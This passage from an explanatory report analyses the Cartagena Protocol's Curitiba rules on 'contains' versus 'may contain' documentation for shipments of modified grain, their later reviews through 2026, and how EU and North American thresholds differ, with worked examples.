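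Mexico's difficulty was with imports. It bought modified maize from the United States and had an arrangement with the United States and Canada that treated a cargo with up to 5 percent modified grain as unmodified. If the Protocol set a stricter rule, Mexico might have to choose between its obligations as a Party and its commitments to its largest trading partner. Marco Antonio Meraz, who led its delegation, told Osava that Mexico did not oppose the word “contains”. He thought the Biosafety Clearing-House could hold so much data on what farmers had planted, and where, that the choice between “contains” and “may contain” would no longer matter.

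Greenpeace accused the United States, Canada, Argentina and agricultural companies of using Mexico and Paraguay as “stalking horses”. Osava also heard talk in the corridors that the United States was behind Mexico's stance. It may have been, but Mexico's own trade is enough to explain what it did.

The sharpest dispute on the final day, Friday 17 March, began at noon. Ivars presented a compromise text that a small group had worked on through the night. She understood that one delegation would add a statement of how it interpreted the text. Mexico then said it had learned that such a statement would have no legal standing, and said it could not accept the compromise. Mexico, supported by Paraguay, asked to put the names and codes in brackets and leave that information to the Clearing-House. The European Union replied that this clearly contradicted the Protocol.

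In the closing session, Mexico asked for several changes. It wanted the Parties to "urge" measures on documentation instead of "requesting" them, which suggests that delegates thought the choice of verb mattered. It also wanted the decision to acknowledge that "may contain" does not require a listing of LMOs, and to refer to Article 24, on trade with non-Parties. The European Union objected that the changes would make the rule weaker than the interim one of 2004.

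Paraguay had a narrower concern about who decides what an exporter ought to know. The draft mentioned “other measures” alongside identity preservation, and Paraguay asked to clarify that these meant the exporting country's measures, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights for Friday, 17 March 2006* (2006).

The session broke off at half past five for informal talks. It resumed at ten to nine, and Ivars announced a package. The package dropped the reference to "other measures". Mexico got a sentence on trade with non-Parties and a paragraph inviting governments to send information to the Clearing-House. The package kept the names and codes and the word "requests". Brazil called the Mexican amendments unnecessary but acceptable, and the meeting closed at a quarter to ten.

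### Decision BS-III/10, paragraph by paragraph

The text of the decision, which delegates called the Curitiba Rules, is in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Handling, transport, packaging and identification of living modified organisms*.

**Paragraphs 1 and 2** allow the information to go on a commercial invoice, another document already in use, or whatever document a country's own rules require. Importers had wanted a stand-alone document because an invoice goes to the buyer and to customs, and the officials responsible for biosafety may never see it. Chetaille notes that these officials would have to rely on customs officers to pass the information on. A country can solve this by requiring a separate document in its own law. The Parties postponed until their fifth meeting the question of whether everyone needs one, and asked governments to report their experience before then.

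Paragraph 3 requires a contact point, which can be the exporter, the importer or an authority that a government designates. The chair's text of March 2005 had specified the last exporter and the first importer, as the grain trade had proposed. Lim and Lim (2006), in *Analysis of key decisions at Biosafety Protocol meeting*, explain that this would have been of little use. For example, if Cargill in Brazil sells to Cargill in South Africa, both contacts belong to the same trading company, and neither may know much about the biology of the crop.

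**Paragraph 4** contains the main rule. Papers must say that a shipment “contains” LMOs if their identity is known “through means such as identity preservation systems”. If it is not known through such means, they must say that the shipment “may contain” one or more LMOs. In both cases they must also give

- a statement that the LMOs are not for intentional introduction into the environment;
- their common and scientific names, and commercial names where available;
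- the transformation event code or, where available, the unique identifier;
- the internet address of the Clearing-House.

The choice between the two phrases depends on whether anyone knows which LMOs are in the cargo, not on whether anyone knows that it contains some. Suppose farmers in one country plant modified seed on nine-tenths of their maize land. A firm that buys from the ordinary bulk supply there can be practically certain that its cargo contains modified maize, but it does not know which events are present, so “may contain” is the correct statement. Under the draft that failed in Montreal, the same firm might have had to write “contains”.

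This condition also gives exporters a reason not to find out what their shipments contain. A firm that keeps crops apart must make a definite statement, while one that mixes them need not. Reporters for Bridges Trade BioRes expected that exporters would largely choose which phrase to use, because the Parties had not said what counts as knowing. Lim and Lim concluded that importing countries should define this in their own laws. Otherwise an exporting country could argue indefinitely that it had no identity preservation system and so could not know.

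The rule covers only LMOs “in commercial production” and authorised under “domestic regulatory frameworks”, so it excludes crops in field trials. By 2005, American farmers had mistakenly grown an unapproved experimental maize called Bt10, and some of it had been exported. An official reading an accurate list of the authorised events in a shipment would not have learned about Bt10, the one illegal event.

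Mexico's sentence, at the end of the paragraph, exempts movements between Parties and non-Parties from these specific requirements. Many delegates thought it superfluous, since a treaty cannot bind a country that has not joined it. But Mexico had joined, and without the sentence others could have argued that it had to demand names and codes for American maize. The paragraph also "urges" governments outside the Protocol to follow the rule. It is hard to see which cargoes this applies to, since their trade with Parties is exempt and the Protocol never covered their trade with each other.

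Braulio Dias of Brazil's environment ministry told Osava he worried that the sentence could also allow complaints at the World Trade Organization against countries that turned away grain for lack of this information.

Paragraph 5, which Mexico rescued, invites governments to tell the Clearing-House which events farmers grow commercially in each planting cycle, and in which areas.

Under paragraph 6, “may contain” does not require a list of LMOs “of species other than those that constitute the shipment”. If a few modified soybeans are left in a hold that then carries maize, the documents for the maize need not mention them. The wording is vague about stray kernels of the *same* species. According to Bridges Trade BioRes, some thought the rules excluded all accidental presence, and others thought they covered all of it. Most non-governmental observers took a middle view, that a maize exporter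 has to list accidental maize events but not accidental soybeans. Garton and colleagues call this the dominant reading. National law still determined how much stray material a country would tolerate before requiring documentation.

Paragraphs 7 and 8 concern the future of “may contain”, and they changed the most during the negotiations. Brazil first proposed that all papers say “contains” by 2010. The negotiators changed this to a review in 2010 “with a view to adopting” a decision, and then to a review in 2010 “with a view to considering” a decision in 2012. “Adopting” would have given the Parties a result to aim for, but the final wording obliges them only to discuss the switch to “contains”, so a Party can discuss it, reject it and still comply. The review must also examine how well developing countries have built the capacity to apply the rules, which gives a reluctant exporter a respectable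 reason to ask for more time.

The remaining paragraphs are about money, training and methods for sampling and detecting LMOs.

### Two papers for a country that grows 20 maize events

In a hypothetical exporting country, farmers grow 20 maize events, all approved there and in the importing country. One exporter has a cargo of MON 810 maize that has been kept separate since the farm. Another has loaded a ship from the bins of an ordinary port elevator. Under paragraphs 3 and 4, their documents would read roughly as follows.

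| | Identity-preserved cargo | Mixed cargo |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | This shipment contains LMOs intended for direct use as food or feed, or for processing | This shipment may contain one or more LMOs intended for direct use as food or feed, or for processing |
| Planting | Not intended for intentional introduction into the environment | Not intended for intentional introduction into the environment |
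| Names | Maize, *Zea mays*; commercial name, if available | Maize, *Zea mays*; commercial names for all 20 events, if available |
| Codes | MON-00810-6 | MON-00810-6 and 19 others |
| Further information | Contact point; address of the Clearing-House | Contact point; address of the Clearing-House |

Apart from any stray kernels, the first paper describes one possible cargo, while the second describes 2^20, or 1,048,576, because each of the 20 events is either in the ship or not. One of these combinations is a cargo with no modified maize at all.

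The million combinations are not equally likely, so an official knows more than that number suggests. A 50,000-ton ship holds about 2,200 truckloads. If one truckload in a hundred carries a certain event, and the ship's loads are a random selection, the chance that the event is missing is 0.99^2200, or less than one in a billion. Even an event in one truckload per thousand would be missing from only about one ship in nine. These figures are only a guide, because real cargoes come from particular districts rather than a random selection. Still, a large mixed cargo almost certainly contains every event that is at all common where the grain was grown. The official cannot tell from the list how much of each event is aboard, or whether the rare ones are there at all.

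The list also isn't specific to this ship. Every exporter of mixed maize in that country could attach the same 20 codes to every cargo all season. So it was reasonable for Meraz to say that the Clearing-House could provide this information. But sending data to the Clearing-House is voluntary, while the list arrives with the grain, and a laboratory at the port can at least use it to see which 20 events to test for.

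Information on where farmers grow each event could shorten the list. If the elevator's grain comes from a district that grows only five of the events, the possible combinations fall from about a million to 2^5, or 32. Paragraph 5 invites governments to publish this information, but paragraph 4 does not clearly oblige exporters to use it, and an exporter who lists all 20 events runs less risk of leaving one out. Aguilar and colleagues report that African delegates had complained in Curitiba that a list of everything an exporting country grows, with no indication of what is likely to be aboard, would leave them with extra risk assessments and more events to detect and monitor than they could manage.

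### How Chatham House and Third World Network read the decision

Lim and Lim published their analysis for Third World Network within days of the agreement in Curitiba, which was reached without a vote. Garton and colleagues wrote theirs for an expert meeting in July 2006 at Chatham House, a research institute in London. Both teams agree that every cargo under the rule needs a list of events, whichever phrase the exporter uses, but they differ over how much power the importing countries had gained.

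One disagreement is about whose authorisation counts. Suppose that the buying country in the example has approved only 12 of the 20 events. Garton and colleagues note that the decision does not say whether "domestic regulatory frameworks" means those of the exporting or the importing country, and fear that exporters will choose whichever suits them. Lim and Lim read it as both. On their view, the cargo may not contain any of the eight unapproved events, and the importing country can refuse any trace of them. They rely on another phrase in paragraph 4, which requires the documentation to comply with "the requirements of the country of import". That phrase is clear enough to support an importer with a strict law, but it does little for countries that had no law yet, including many in Africa.

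Lim and Lim apply the same reasoning to trade with non-Parties. They want importing Parties to write the Curitiba requirements into their own laws as a minimum for all imported grain, including grain from the United States. They also argue that the rest of the decision applies to trade with non-Parties, because the exemption mentions only the requirements in paragraph 4. This argument is weaker, since the remaining paragraphs contain little about what is in a cargo. Garton and colleagues think the exemption only repeats what was already in the Protocol. They are more worried about the World Trade Organization, because a country with strict identification rules would have to show that those rules conform to the organization's agreements.

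They also see the costs differently. Garton and colleagues expect exporters to need identity preservation and testing before they can write "contains". Garton and colleagues therefore want help for developing countries such as Peru and Paraguay, which compete with exporters outside the Protocol. Lim and Lim welcome the shift of costs to the exporting side. They accept aid for governments, but not for the international trading companies that run silos and ports.

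The two accounts differ most over 2012. Lim and Lim write of the “scheduled expiry” of “may contain” and argue that it should no longer be an option after the interim period. They point out that the decision to be considered is one to “ensure” that shipping documents say “contains”. Garton and colleagues describe the end of “may contain” as a proposal that had been watered down. The wording supports Garton and colleagues, because paragraph 7 commits the Parties only to considering a decision that would “ensure” the change. If the Parties could not agree in 2012, exporters of mixed grain could go on writing “may contain”.

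## Reviews and practice since 2006: why “may contain” stayed

The Parties had agreed in Curitiba that in 2012 they would consider whether the papers for every cargo of modified grain should say “contains”. They postponed that question in 2010, and in 2014 they adopted a decision that did not mention it. An exporter of mixed grain can still write “may contain” and list every event that might be in the cargo. Critics argued in 2014 that such lists push importing countries into approving crops they would otherwise not approve. Since then the Parties have worked mainly on laboratory testing and very little on paperwork.

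### Nagoya, 2010: “limited experience”

Delegates reviewed the documentation rule at the fifth meeting (MOP-5), in Nagoya, Japan, in October 2010. Many countries wanted to delay the decision on “contains”. They said they had little experience with the rule and lacked the capacity to provide the necessary information, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 12 October 2010* (2010). Norway and Bolivia wanted governments to apply the rule faster. South Africa and Argentina warned that documentation could become a barrier to trade. Iran, South Korea, the African countries and Third World Network called for a stand-alone document, but the Philippines thought it unnecessary.

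In decision BS-V/8, the Parties postponed the question of “contains” to their seventh meeting because of “the limited experience gained to date”. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–15 October 2010* (2010) gives the eighth meeting, but the adopted text from the Convention on Biological Diversity names the seventh. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 13 October 2010* (2010), Bolivia asked the Parties to consider the stand-alone document at the same time, and the European Union asked governments to report obstacles and training needs along with their experience. The decision includes both requests.

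Limited experience was a reasonable ground for delay, but it also suited governments that did not want the switch. Governments learn how the rule works by requiring the papers and checking them, so those opposed could add to the shortage of experience by doing neither. American cargoes added little experience because the rule exempts trade with non-Parties. But the delay was not purely tactical, since some Parties still had no working biosafety law. BS-V/8 urges them to speed up their legislation.

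Money was another obstacle. The African countries asked for help to build laboratories. A draft recommended that the Global Environment Facility, a fund that finances the Convention's work in developing countries, support the capacity to identify LMOs in grain shipments. The European Union proposed deleting this and several other recommendations as too specific or outside the fund's mandate, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 14 October 2010* (2010). Although governments had given lack of capacity as a reason to wait, the Parties settled on a weaker request, asking the fund to take the identification requirements into account in its activities.

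BS-V/8 also encourages Parties to have domestic systems that prevent people from using imported food grain for other purposes, such as planting. In 2000 the importing side had argued that many developing countries could not enforce the difference between food and seed inside their borders, but the 2010 decision left enforcement to those countries.

None of this caused much dispute. The closing session adopted the text without amendment, whereas the same subject had kept delegates up through the night in Montreal and Curitiba. Many delegates at this meeting were busy negotiating a different treaty, on sharing the benefits of genetic resources. One delegate suggested to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin that modified organisms were “becoming too commonplace to compete with climate change” for attention.

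### Pyeongchang, 2014: a decision without “contains”

No decision was made in 2012, the year Lim and Lim had expected “may contain” to expire. Delegates returned to the subject at the seventh meeting (MOP-7) in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 30 September 2014. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2014), they concentrated on whether grain needed a stand-alone document and whether the Protocol needed its own transport standards.

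The African Group wanted a stand-alone document. South Africa broke with the group and opposed it, as did Brazil, Paraguay, the European Union, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Uruguay, Ecuador and Honduras. The European Union had defended names and codes against Mexico in 2006, but it sided with the exporters on the stand-alone document. Norway, Bolivia, Qatar, Moldova and Peru proposed to keep the question under review and collect more experience. Peru and the African Group pointed out that few governments had sent in their views, and thought this was a poor basis for closing the matter.

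The European Union then suggested a compromise, and the working group approved the draft decision the next day. In decision BS-VII/8 (Convention on Biological Diversity, *Handling, transport, packaging and identification (Article 18)*), the Parties asked each other to keep putting the information agreed in 2006 into existing documents, and decided that a further review of the stand-alone document was not required “unless a subsequent meeting of the Parties so decides”. The secretariat had proposed reviewing the item at the ninth meeting, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Meeting* (2014), but the adopted text sets no date.

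BS-VII/8 has no paragraph on “contains”. The Parties had agreed in 2010 to decide on it in Pyeongchang, but when they met there they did not adopt, reject or postpone it. One could argue that the task is still open, as the European Community did in 2005 when the Parties missed the treaty's deadline. The argument was stronger in 2005 because Article 18 required a decision on detailed requirements. The switch to “contains” rested only on an earlier decision of the Parties, in which they had promised only to consider it, so they were able to drop it by not returning to it, and did.

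It is less clear why the importing countries dropped the issue. They may have thought a separate document would be more useful, since biosafety officials who never see an invoice gain nothing from better wording on it. They also had little to bargain with, because “may contain” would stay in force if no agreement was reached.

### The objection that exporters can choose not to know

Two civil-society groups, ECOROPA and EcoNexus, argued against the phrase “may contain” in Pyeongchang. *Intervention on Article 18* (2014) gives their argument in a few sentences.

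It starts from the groups' view that the Curitiba rule exists because Parties want to know which LMOs cross their borders and to share that knowledge. In practice, they said, exporters can choose “not to know”. An exporter lists every event of the crop grown in its country and does not try to find out which ones are in the ship. If the importing country has not approved one of the listed events, it cannot accept the cargo, even if that event is not in it. To keep buying, it has to approve everything the exporting country has approved. The groups called this “all-or-nothing” approach an undue pressure on a country's right to make its own decisions, and asked Parties to reduce the use of “may contain”.

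The first part of the argument is sound, since the Curitiba rule doesn't require exporters to find out what a shipment contains. The word "choose" is a little unfair to grain elevator operators, who mix grain to meet a grade rather than to avoid paperwork.

The argument that the list leads to refused cargo is weaker. It depends on the importing country treating a listed event as enough reason to refuse a shipment, and on that event often being absent. If the event is usually aboard, a document stating the exact contents would lead to the same refusal.

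We can check this with the 20-event cargo. Suppose again that a 50,000-ton ship holds 2,200 truckloads, drawn at random from the country's maize. The table gives the chance that a ship is free of events the importing country has not approved.

| Truckloads that carry each unapproved event | One of the 20 events unapproved | Eight of the 20 unapproved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% | Practically zero |
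| 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 84% |

When eight unapproved events are present at a rate of one truckload in a thousand, almost every ship carries at least one of them. A country that tolerates none would be right to refuse the shipment based on the list. Mixing causes the problem in this case, so changing the wording on the invoice would not solve it.

The objection is much stronger for a single rare event. If one truckload in 10,000 carries it, an official who refuses every cargo that lists it turns away about four ships without it for each ship that has it aboard. Rare events are often new ones that farmers have only begun to plant and other governments have had the least time to assess. So the pressure to approve is probably greatest in the first seasons after an exporting country releases a new crop, when the list is least accurate about any one ship's cargo.

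But an importing country does not have to refuse a shipment because the list includes an event it has not approved. It can test for that event instead. If it has approved 19 of the 20 listed events, its laboratory needs to test only for the remaining one. A sample could miss a single truckload, but a country may accept that risk. Only countries with a working laboratory or the money to hire one have this option. The groups' argument therefore applies best to poorer importers, which may have to choose between approving the whole list and going without the grain.

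### What Mexico and the grain trade answered

According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summary, Mexico replied that under an earlier decision “may contain” does not require a list of LMOs other than those that constitute the shipment. The sentence in the Curitiba decision is narrower, since it exempts only LMOs of other *species*. A maize exporter may leave out soybean events, but the groups were complaining about maize events on the papers for maize. Either Mexico misread the sentence or the summary left out “species”, and the exemption as written does not answer the groups' objection.

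The International Grain Trade Coalition also spoke in Pyeongchang, but the official report of the meeting does not include its remarks. Its secretary general, Teresa Babuscio, had presented the trade's case to customs officers at a workshop in Ljubljana, Slovenia, in April 2011. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Workshop* (2011) summarises her talk. She repeated that bulk handling cannot keep varieties completely separate and that even identity preservation cannot guarantee purity. She said further documentation requirements would make bulk handling significantly more expensive, which would endanger food security, mainly in developing countries that import grain.

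This is a good answer to the suggestion that exporters could simply write down what is aboard. But it does not justify listing all 20 events when the grain comes from a district that grows five, because an exporter could shorten that list without segregating anything. The warning about food security also applies to long lists, since a country that refuses a clean ship because of one pays more for its grain.

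Babuscio also said that exporters and importers usually start negotiating three to six months before a shipment. A buyer can therefore ask for the list of events before signing, and a cargo with an unapproved event on its papers should seldom reach the port. The pressure that the two groups described would mostly come earlier, with grain buyers having fewer suppliers to choose from or asking their own government for faster approval.

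### The papers at the port

It is hard to say how many governments require these papers for grain. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the secretariat's summary for the 2008 meeting covered governments' experience with the papers for laboratory material and seed, but those duties are separate from the one for grain. The Parties' fifth national reports, due on 28 February 2026, may make this clearer.

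Exporters put the information on the commercial invoice. Babuscio told the officers in Ljubljana that the trade wanted to use the invoice because it was the only document that accompanied all cross-border shipments. The coalition had issued guidance, its Notice to Trade no. 7, after the Curitiba decision. She showed examples of invoices with the required information, but the workshop's report does not reproduce them. The trade's older sentence, “This shipment may contain”, meets the later rule once the details agreed in Curitiba are added.

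Erie Tamale of the Convention's secretariat said that customs officers who receive such an invoice should check that the import has the necessary approval and papers. They should also inspect shipments to compare the contents with the papers, look for illegal or unintentional movements, and report arrivals to the responsible authorities. His colleague Kathryn Garforth showed them how to search the Clearing-House with a unique identifier. She expected them to use it mostly to find the right national authority and to see whether their government allowed a particular LMO.

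An officer looks up one code for an identity-preserved cargo of MON 810, but must look up 20 for the mixed cargo to see whether any lacks approval. The same 20 codes apply to every mixed maize cargo from that country all season, so this check is a formality after the first ship, while checking that the contents match the papers requires laboratory testing.

Slovenia's customs service explained how it chose which cargoes to examine. In the ordinary procedure, officers made random checks and consulted the European Union's online tariff database. In a second procedure, they combined information from several sources into risk profiles and picked out shipments that matched. Slovenian legislation and an agreement with the environment ministry gave them authority to check cargoes' papers and identity and to detain suspect ones. The system was fairly complete, and the country had its own laboratories.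 The participants, from 14 countries in and around central and eastern Europe, listed things to do at home, including setting up a sampling procedure and getting ministries and customs to work together. They also agreed to discuss online how to harmonise identification documents.

### From paperwork to detection

Sampling and detection had been on the Parties' agenda since at least 2008. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Relevant documents on handling, transport, packaging and identification* lists two sets of papers on them for that year's meeting. It lists nothing about shipping documents from after the 2014 meeting, but work on detection continued. In 2016 the Parties invited each other to report their detection capacity and needs, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Unintentional transboundary movements and emergency measures (Article 17)* (2018). In 2022 they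 welcomed a training manual for laboratories.

The fullest text so far is decision CP-11/8, *Detection and identification of living modified organisms* (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2024), which the Parties adopted in Cali, Colombia, on 30 October 2024. The Parties noted with concern that new techniques need expensive laboratories and supplies, and that some developing countries cannot get the chemicals. They asked for technical material to update the manual, including material on new forms of the polymerase chain reaction, a method that copies a chosen stretch of DNA until an instrument can measure it. They invited each other to share experience with detecting unauthorised LMOs and plants that combine several events. They also encouraged regional laboratory networks, urged Parties to finance laboratories in developing countries, and encouraged LMO developers to share their detection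 methods.

CP-11/8 does not mention Article 18 or shipping papers. The move to detection fills one gap in the paper rule, since a test can find an event like Bt10, which an honest exporter's list of authorised crops would not include. A laboratory that can test also gives an importing country an alternative to refusing the whole list. But in 2000 the importers had wanted the firms that mixed the grain to pay for finding out what was in it, whereas a government that tests at the port pays for this itself, with whatever help other governments choose to give.

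Testing also cannot fully replace the list. A laboratory needs to know which events to look for and have a method for detecting each one, and CP-11/8 only encourages developers to supply these methods. Even a list of 20 codes is useful to a laboratory with a small budget.

In September 2025 the secretariat brought experts back to Ljubljana for a workshop on detecting and identifying LMOs and on the role of customs in enforcing the Protocol. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Overview of activities for Parties and observers in the 2025-2026 biennium* (2026) gives the dates as 22 to 26 September. The 2011 workshop there had been about “identification and documentation”. The new title fits the change of emphasis, although the officers in 2011 had also visited laboratories. The network of laboratories held online discussions in November 2025, and the secretariat scheduled a call for technical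 material for February to May 2026.

### Yerevan, 2026

The twelfth meeting (MOP-12) took place in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity's plan of preparatory work, last updated that January, lists detection as a subject for the meeting, but the only action planned for the Parties was to consider the collected technical documents. The plan does not include documentation under Article 18.

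EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026) reported that delegates adopted 14 decisions at a session on 23 October, eight of them under the Cartagena Protocol by the International Institute for Sustainable Development's count. The Convention on Biological Diversity's closing statement on 31 October singled out the decision on risk assessment of LMOs and did not mention shipping papers.

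The plan and the press release are not a full record of what the Parties adopted, so one of the eight decisions could contain a line on documentation. But the Parties are very unlikely to have reopened a dispute that once held up a treaty without preparing for it or announcing it afterwards. As far as the public record shows, the Curitiba rule still applies, and the question of a stand-alone document is closed until the Parties reopen it at a later meeting. They now meet alongside the Convention's conference, so the next opportunity should come in Ecuador in 2028.

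## The European Union and North America: two sets of rules for the same cargoes

The Parties never agreed how much modified grain a cargo may hold before its papers have to mention it. The European Union set the threshold at 0.9 percent in September 2003, and Mexico, Canada and the United States agreed on 5 percent a month later. All of these governments maintained that their rules complied with Article 18. A cargo of soybeans with a modified content between the two thresholds can therefore need a full set of papers in Rotterdam but no statement in Veracruz.

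### What European traders must tell each other

The European Union's main law on tracing and labelling modified organisms is *Regulation (EC) No 1830/2003* (2003). It covers every firm that sells or receives modified products in the Union, but not the final consumer. The first firm to sell a modified cargo must tell the buyer in writing that it contains modified organisms and give the unique identifier of each one. Each firm that resells the cargo must pass this information on in writing to the next firm. For five years after each transaction, a firm must be able to produce the information and name the firms it bought from and sold to.

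An inspector can use these records to follow a lot from a feed mill back to the port. The regulation also covers products that are no longer alive. A firm that sells oil from modified soybeans has to tell the buyer that the oil comes from modified plants, but it does not have to name the events. If regulators found a fault in one soybean event, they could use the identifiers to find the beans, but they would have to trace the oil forward from the mill's purchase records.

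Shoppers get less detail than firms do. A packet of modified soybeans must carry the words “This product contains genetically modified organisms”, or the same sentence naming the organism. For loose beans, the words must appear on or beside the display.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 65/2004* (2004) sets the rules for the identifiers. A company applying to sell a modified plant checks the OECD's database and the Biosafety Clearing-House for an existing code, and creates one if there is none. Two or three characters stand for the company, five or six stand for the event, and the last is a check digit. The company calculates this digit by counting A as 1, B as 2 and so on, adding up all the characters, and then adding the digits of the result until a single digit remains. For MON-00810 the sum is 13 + 15 + 14 + 8 + 1 = 51, and 5 + 1 = 6, which gives MON-00810-6. A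 clerk who mistypes 00810 as 00820 can catch the error because the check digit should then be 7, not 6. The check does not detect swapped characters, since 00180 also gives 6.

### A list of what went into the mixture

The European Union's traceability regulation relaxes the identification rules for mixed grain sold only for direct use as food or feed, or for processing. Instead of the ordinary identification, a firm may provide a declaration of use and a list of identifiers for all the modified organisms “used to constitute the mixture”. The firm must still state that the product contains modified organisms.

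This can look much like the invoice for a "may contain" cargo, with the same 20 codes, but a European firm lists events that went into the mix, while an exporter under the Curitiba rule lists events that might be aboard. Suppose a silo operator in Rotterdam mixes three lots. The first lot's papers list events A and B, the second's B and C, and the third's only D. The operator lists A, B, C and D on the papers for the mix. The list grows as grain moves from silo to silo, and it gives no proportions, so the last buyer cannot tell whether D makes up half the grain or a few kernels. But an inspector can compare the list with the papers for the three lots. A port official who receives a "may contain" list can check it only against a register of approved crops or a laboratory test.

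The system is weakest at its first step, because an importer whose grain came from an American port elevator has no earlier papers to combine. The importer can either test the grain or list every event that American farmers grow. The second option produces the same list as Curitiba, under a heading that implies more certainty. The legislators may have foreseen trouble here, because they told the Commission to report on the regulation by October 2005 and to pay particular attention to the mixtures clause. The clause was still in the consolidated text of 2019.

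Listing everything also carries a risk for the importer. The regulation covers products legally on the European market, so an importer who lists an unapproved event is declaring an illegal cargo. ECOROPA and EcoNexus complained of this all-or-nothing pressure in Pyeongchang, but the Union has laboratories and can test instead of guessing.

A separate law, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1946/2003* (2003), implements the Protocol for exports; legislators thought existing law already covered imports. A European exporter must state in a document with the cargo that it contains modified organisms, not that it “may contain” them, and must give their codes if they have any. For grain, the exporter must add that it is for food, feed or processing and not for release into the environment, and name a contact point. The regulation does not require codes for mixtures. These fall under the Union's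 traceability rules, which use a list of the organisms that went into the mixture.

These duties apply whether or not the destination is a Party. Exporters also may not ship modified grain that lacks European approval unless the destination country has expressly agreed to take it. These rules are stricter than the Protocol, but strict rules are easier for the EU to adopt because European farmers grow very little modified grain and so have little to export.

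### The North American arrangement of 2003

Exporting countries met in Buenos Aires in July 2003, shortly before the Protocol came into force, and agreed on the common elements of a model arrangement for shipping papers. In October, Mexico, Canada and the United States signed their own version, *Documentation Requirements for Living Modified Organisms*. The three-page document follows the proposal of Stephens's grain coalition on almost every point.

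As in that proposal, the exporter writes “may contain” on the invoice if the exporting country has authorised or sells a modified organism of the same species, unless the contract defines the cargo as a “non-LMO shipment”. A non-LMO shipment must be at least 95 percent unmodified, and the definition must not conflict with the importing country's regulations. The exporter can also omit the statement if no modified organism of that species is on the market in the exporting country. For example, a country that has approved a modified wheat can ship wheat without the statement if nobody sells the modified wheat yet.

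A private contract may therefore allow at most 5 percent, though a buyer can insist on 1 percent. A cargo with 8 percent is legal under the arrangement, but its invoice needs the “may contain” statement.

A further sentence provides that adventitious presence in a non-LMO shipment should not trigger the statement. This plainly covers a few modified maize kernels in a cargo of sorghum, but it is less clear whether it covers a cargo of “non-LMO” soybeans that turns out to be 7 percent modified by accident. That cargo probably needs the statement, because otherwise the 95 percent minimum would have almost no effect.

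The invoice does not include event names or codes. The contact points are the last exporter and the first importer. The importer must keep the invoice, but for no set period, whereas European firms must keep records for five years.

Mexico is a Party to the Protocol, but Canada and the United States are not. Article 24 allowed Mexico to make the arrangement with them as long as its terms were consistent with the Protocol's objective, which is a looser test than compliance with Article 18. Article 14, which governs arrangements between Parties, also requires that they provide no less protection than the Protocol does. The three governments wrote that their arrangement also met this requirement, in case Canada or the United States joined the Protocol.

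In October 2003, Canada, Mexico and the United States could reasonably defend using the standard invoice, because the Parties had not yet settled the details of Article 18. The 5 percent exception was harder to defend, since Article 18 has no exemption for cargoes with only a small share of modified organisms. The case for the invoice weakened in 2006, when the Curitiba rule added names and codes, although Mexico had by then obtained a sentence exempting trade with non-Parties.

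Third World Network considered the arrangement a loss for Mexico. It reported that Mexico's Congress had summoned the agriculture ministry official who signed it to explain himself, and that he had become a member of the Protocol's Compliance Committee. The arrangement expressly preserved Mexico's right to refuse imports, but Mexico gave up information, and in return its buyers could keep importing American maize with minimal paperwork.

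The arrangement was to run for two years and could continue if all three governments agreed. In Curitiba in March 2006, after the two years had ended, Mexico still treated it as a commitment, so the governments had presumably extended it. It is uncertain whether it remains in effect in 2026.

### A soybean cargo with 2 percent modified beans

Suppose a ship carries 50,000 tons of American soybeans that the exporter has sold as non-modified. Tests show that 2 percent of the cargo, or 1,000 tons, is modified. The modified beans got in by accident, and the destination has approved all the genetic modifications they contain.

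If the ship goes to Mexico under the arrangement, the default is a “may contain” statement, because farmers in the United States grow modified soybeans commercially. But the contract defines the cargo as non-LMO and the beans are 98 percent unmodified, so the exporter can leave the statement off unless the definition conflicts with Mexican regulations. Mexican officials then learn nothing from the invoice about the 1,000 tons of modified beans. If the contract had been for ordinary soybeans, the exporter would have had to write “may contain” even if no modified beans were aboard. The arrangement does not cover consumer labels.

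If the ship goes to Rotterdam, the importer has to tell the next firm that the cargo contains modified soybeans and give their identifiers, because the 2 percent is over the European Union's limit. Beans intended for direct processing are exempt from this paperwork only if modified material makes up no more than 0.9 percent and its presence is accidental or technically unavoidable. *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003* (2003) sets the same 0.9 percent limit for food and feed.

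The importer bought the beans as unmodified and probably has no identifiers to give. The mixtures clause is little help, because nobody used the stray beans to make up a mixture. In practice the importer has to pay a laboratory to find out which events the beans contain. Every later firm then passes the information on and keeps its records for five years. A shop that sells the beans in packets needs the label. A mill that crushes them must tell its customers in writing that the oil and meal come from modified soybeans, and bottled oil also needs a label.

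| Share of modified beans in the “non-modified” cargo | United States to Mexico | Into the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | No statement | No papers or labels, if the presence is accidental or unavoidable |
| 2 percent | No statement | Written “contains” statement, identifiers, five-year records, labels |
| 6 percent | “May contain” on the invoice | The same as for 2 percent |

Under the condition in the first row, a European trader who deliberately blends in half a percent of modified beans must provide the same papers as one whose cargo contains 2 percent. No test can show how the modified beans got there, so a firm that wants the exemption needs records of how it kept the crops apart.

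### Why the Parties never agreed on a threshold

No single international threshold would have suited every country. At 0.9 percent, North American exporters would have had to clean up or document cargoes that their own governments accepted as non-LMO. At 5 percent, exporters could have shipped a cargo that European law treats as modified without saying so in the documents. A country that had approved no modified crops had reason to want a threshold of zero. New Zealand had already opposed thresholds in Montreal, and the Parties left them out in Curitiba.

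A threshold between 0.9 and 5 percent would not have been much of a compromise either, because the two figures serve different purposes, and negotiators would first have had to agree on what the duty to document was. In Europe, any modified content triggers the duty, except for accidental traces of up to 0.9 percent. In North America, the duty applies to the whole crop, modified or not, and the 5 percent figure determines when a contract can lift it.

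Because the number was left to national law, an exporter that sells the same soybeans to both markets has to keep them pure enough for the stricter one or decide before loading where each ship will go. Each importing country also has to defend its own number under trade law.

### What trade law adds

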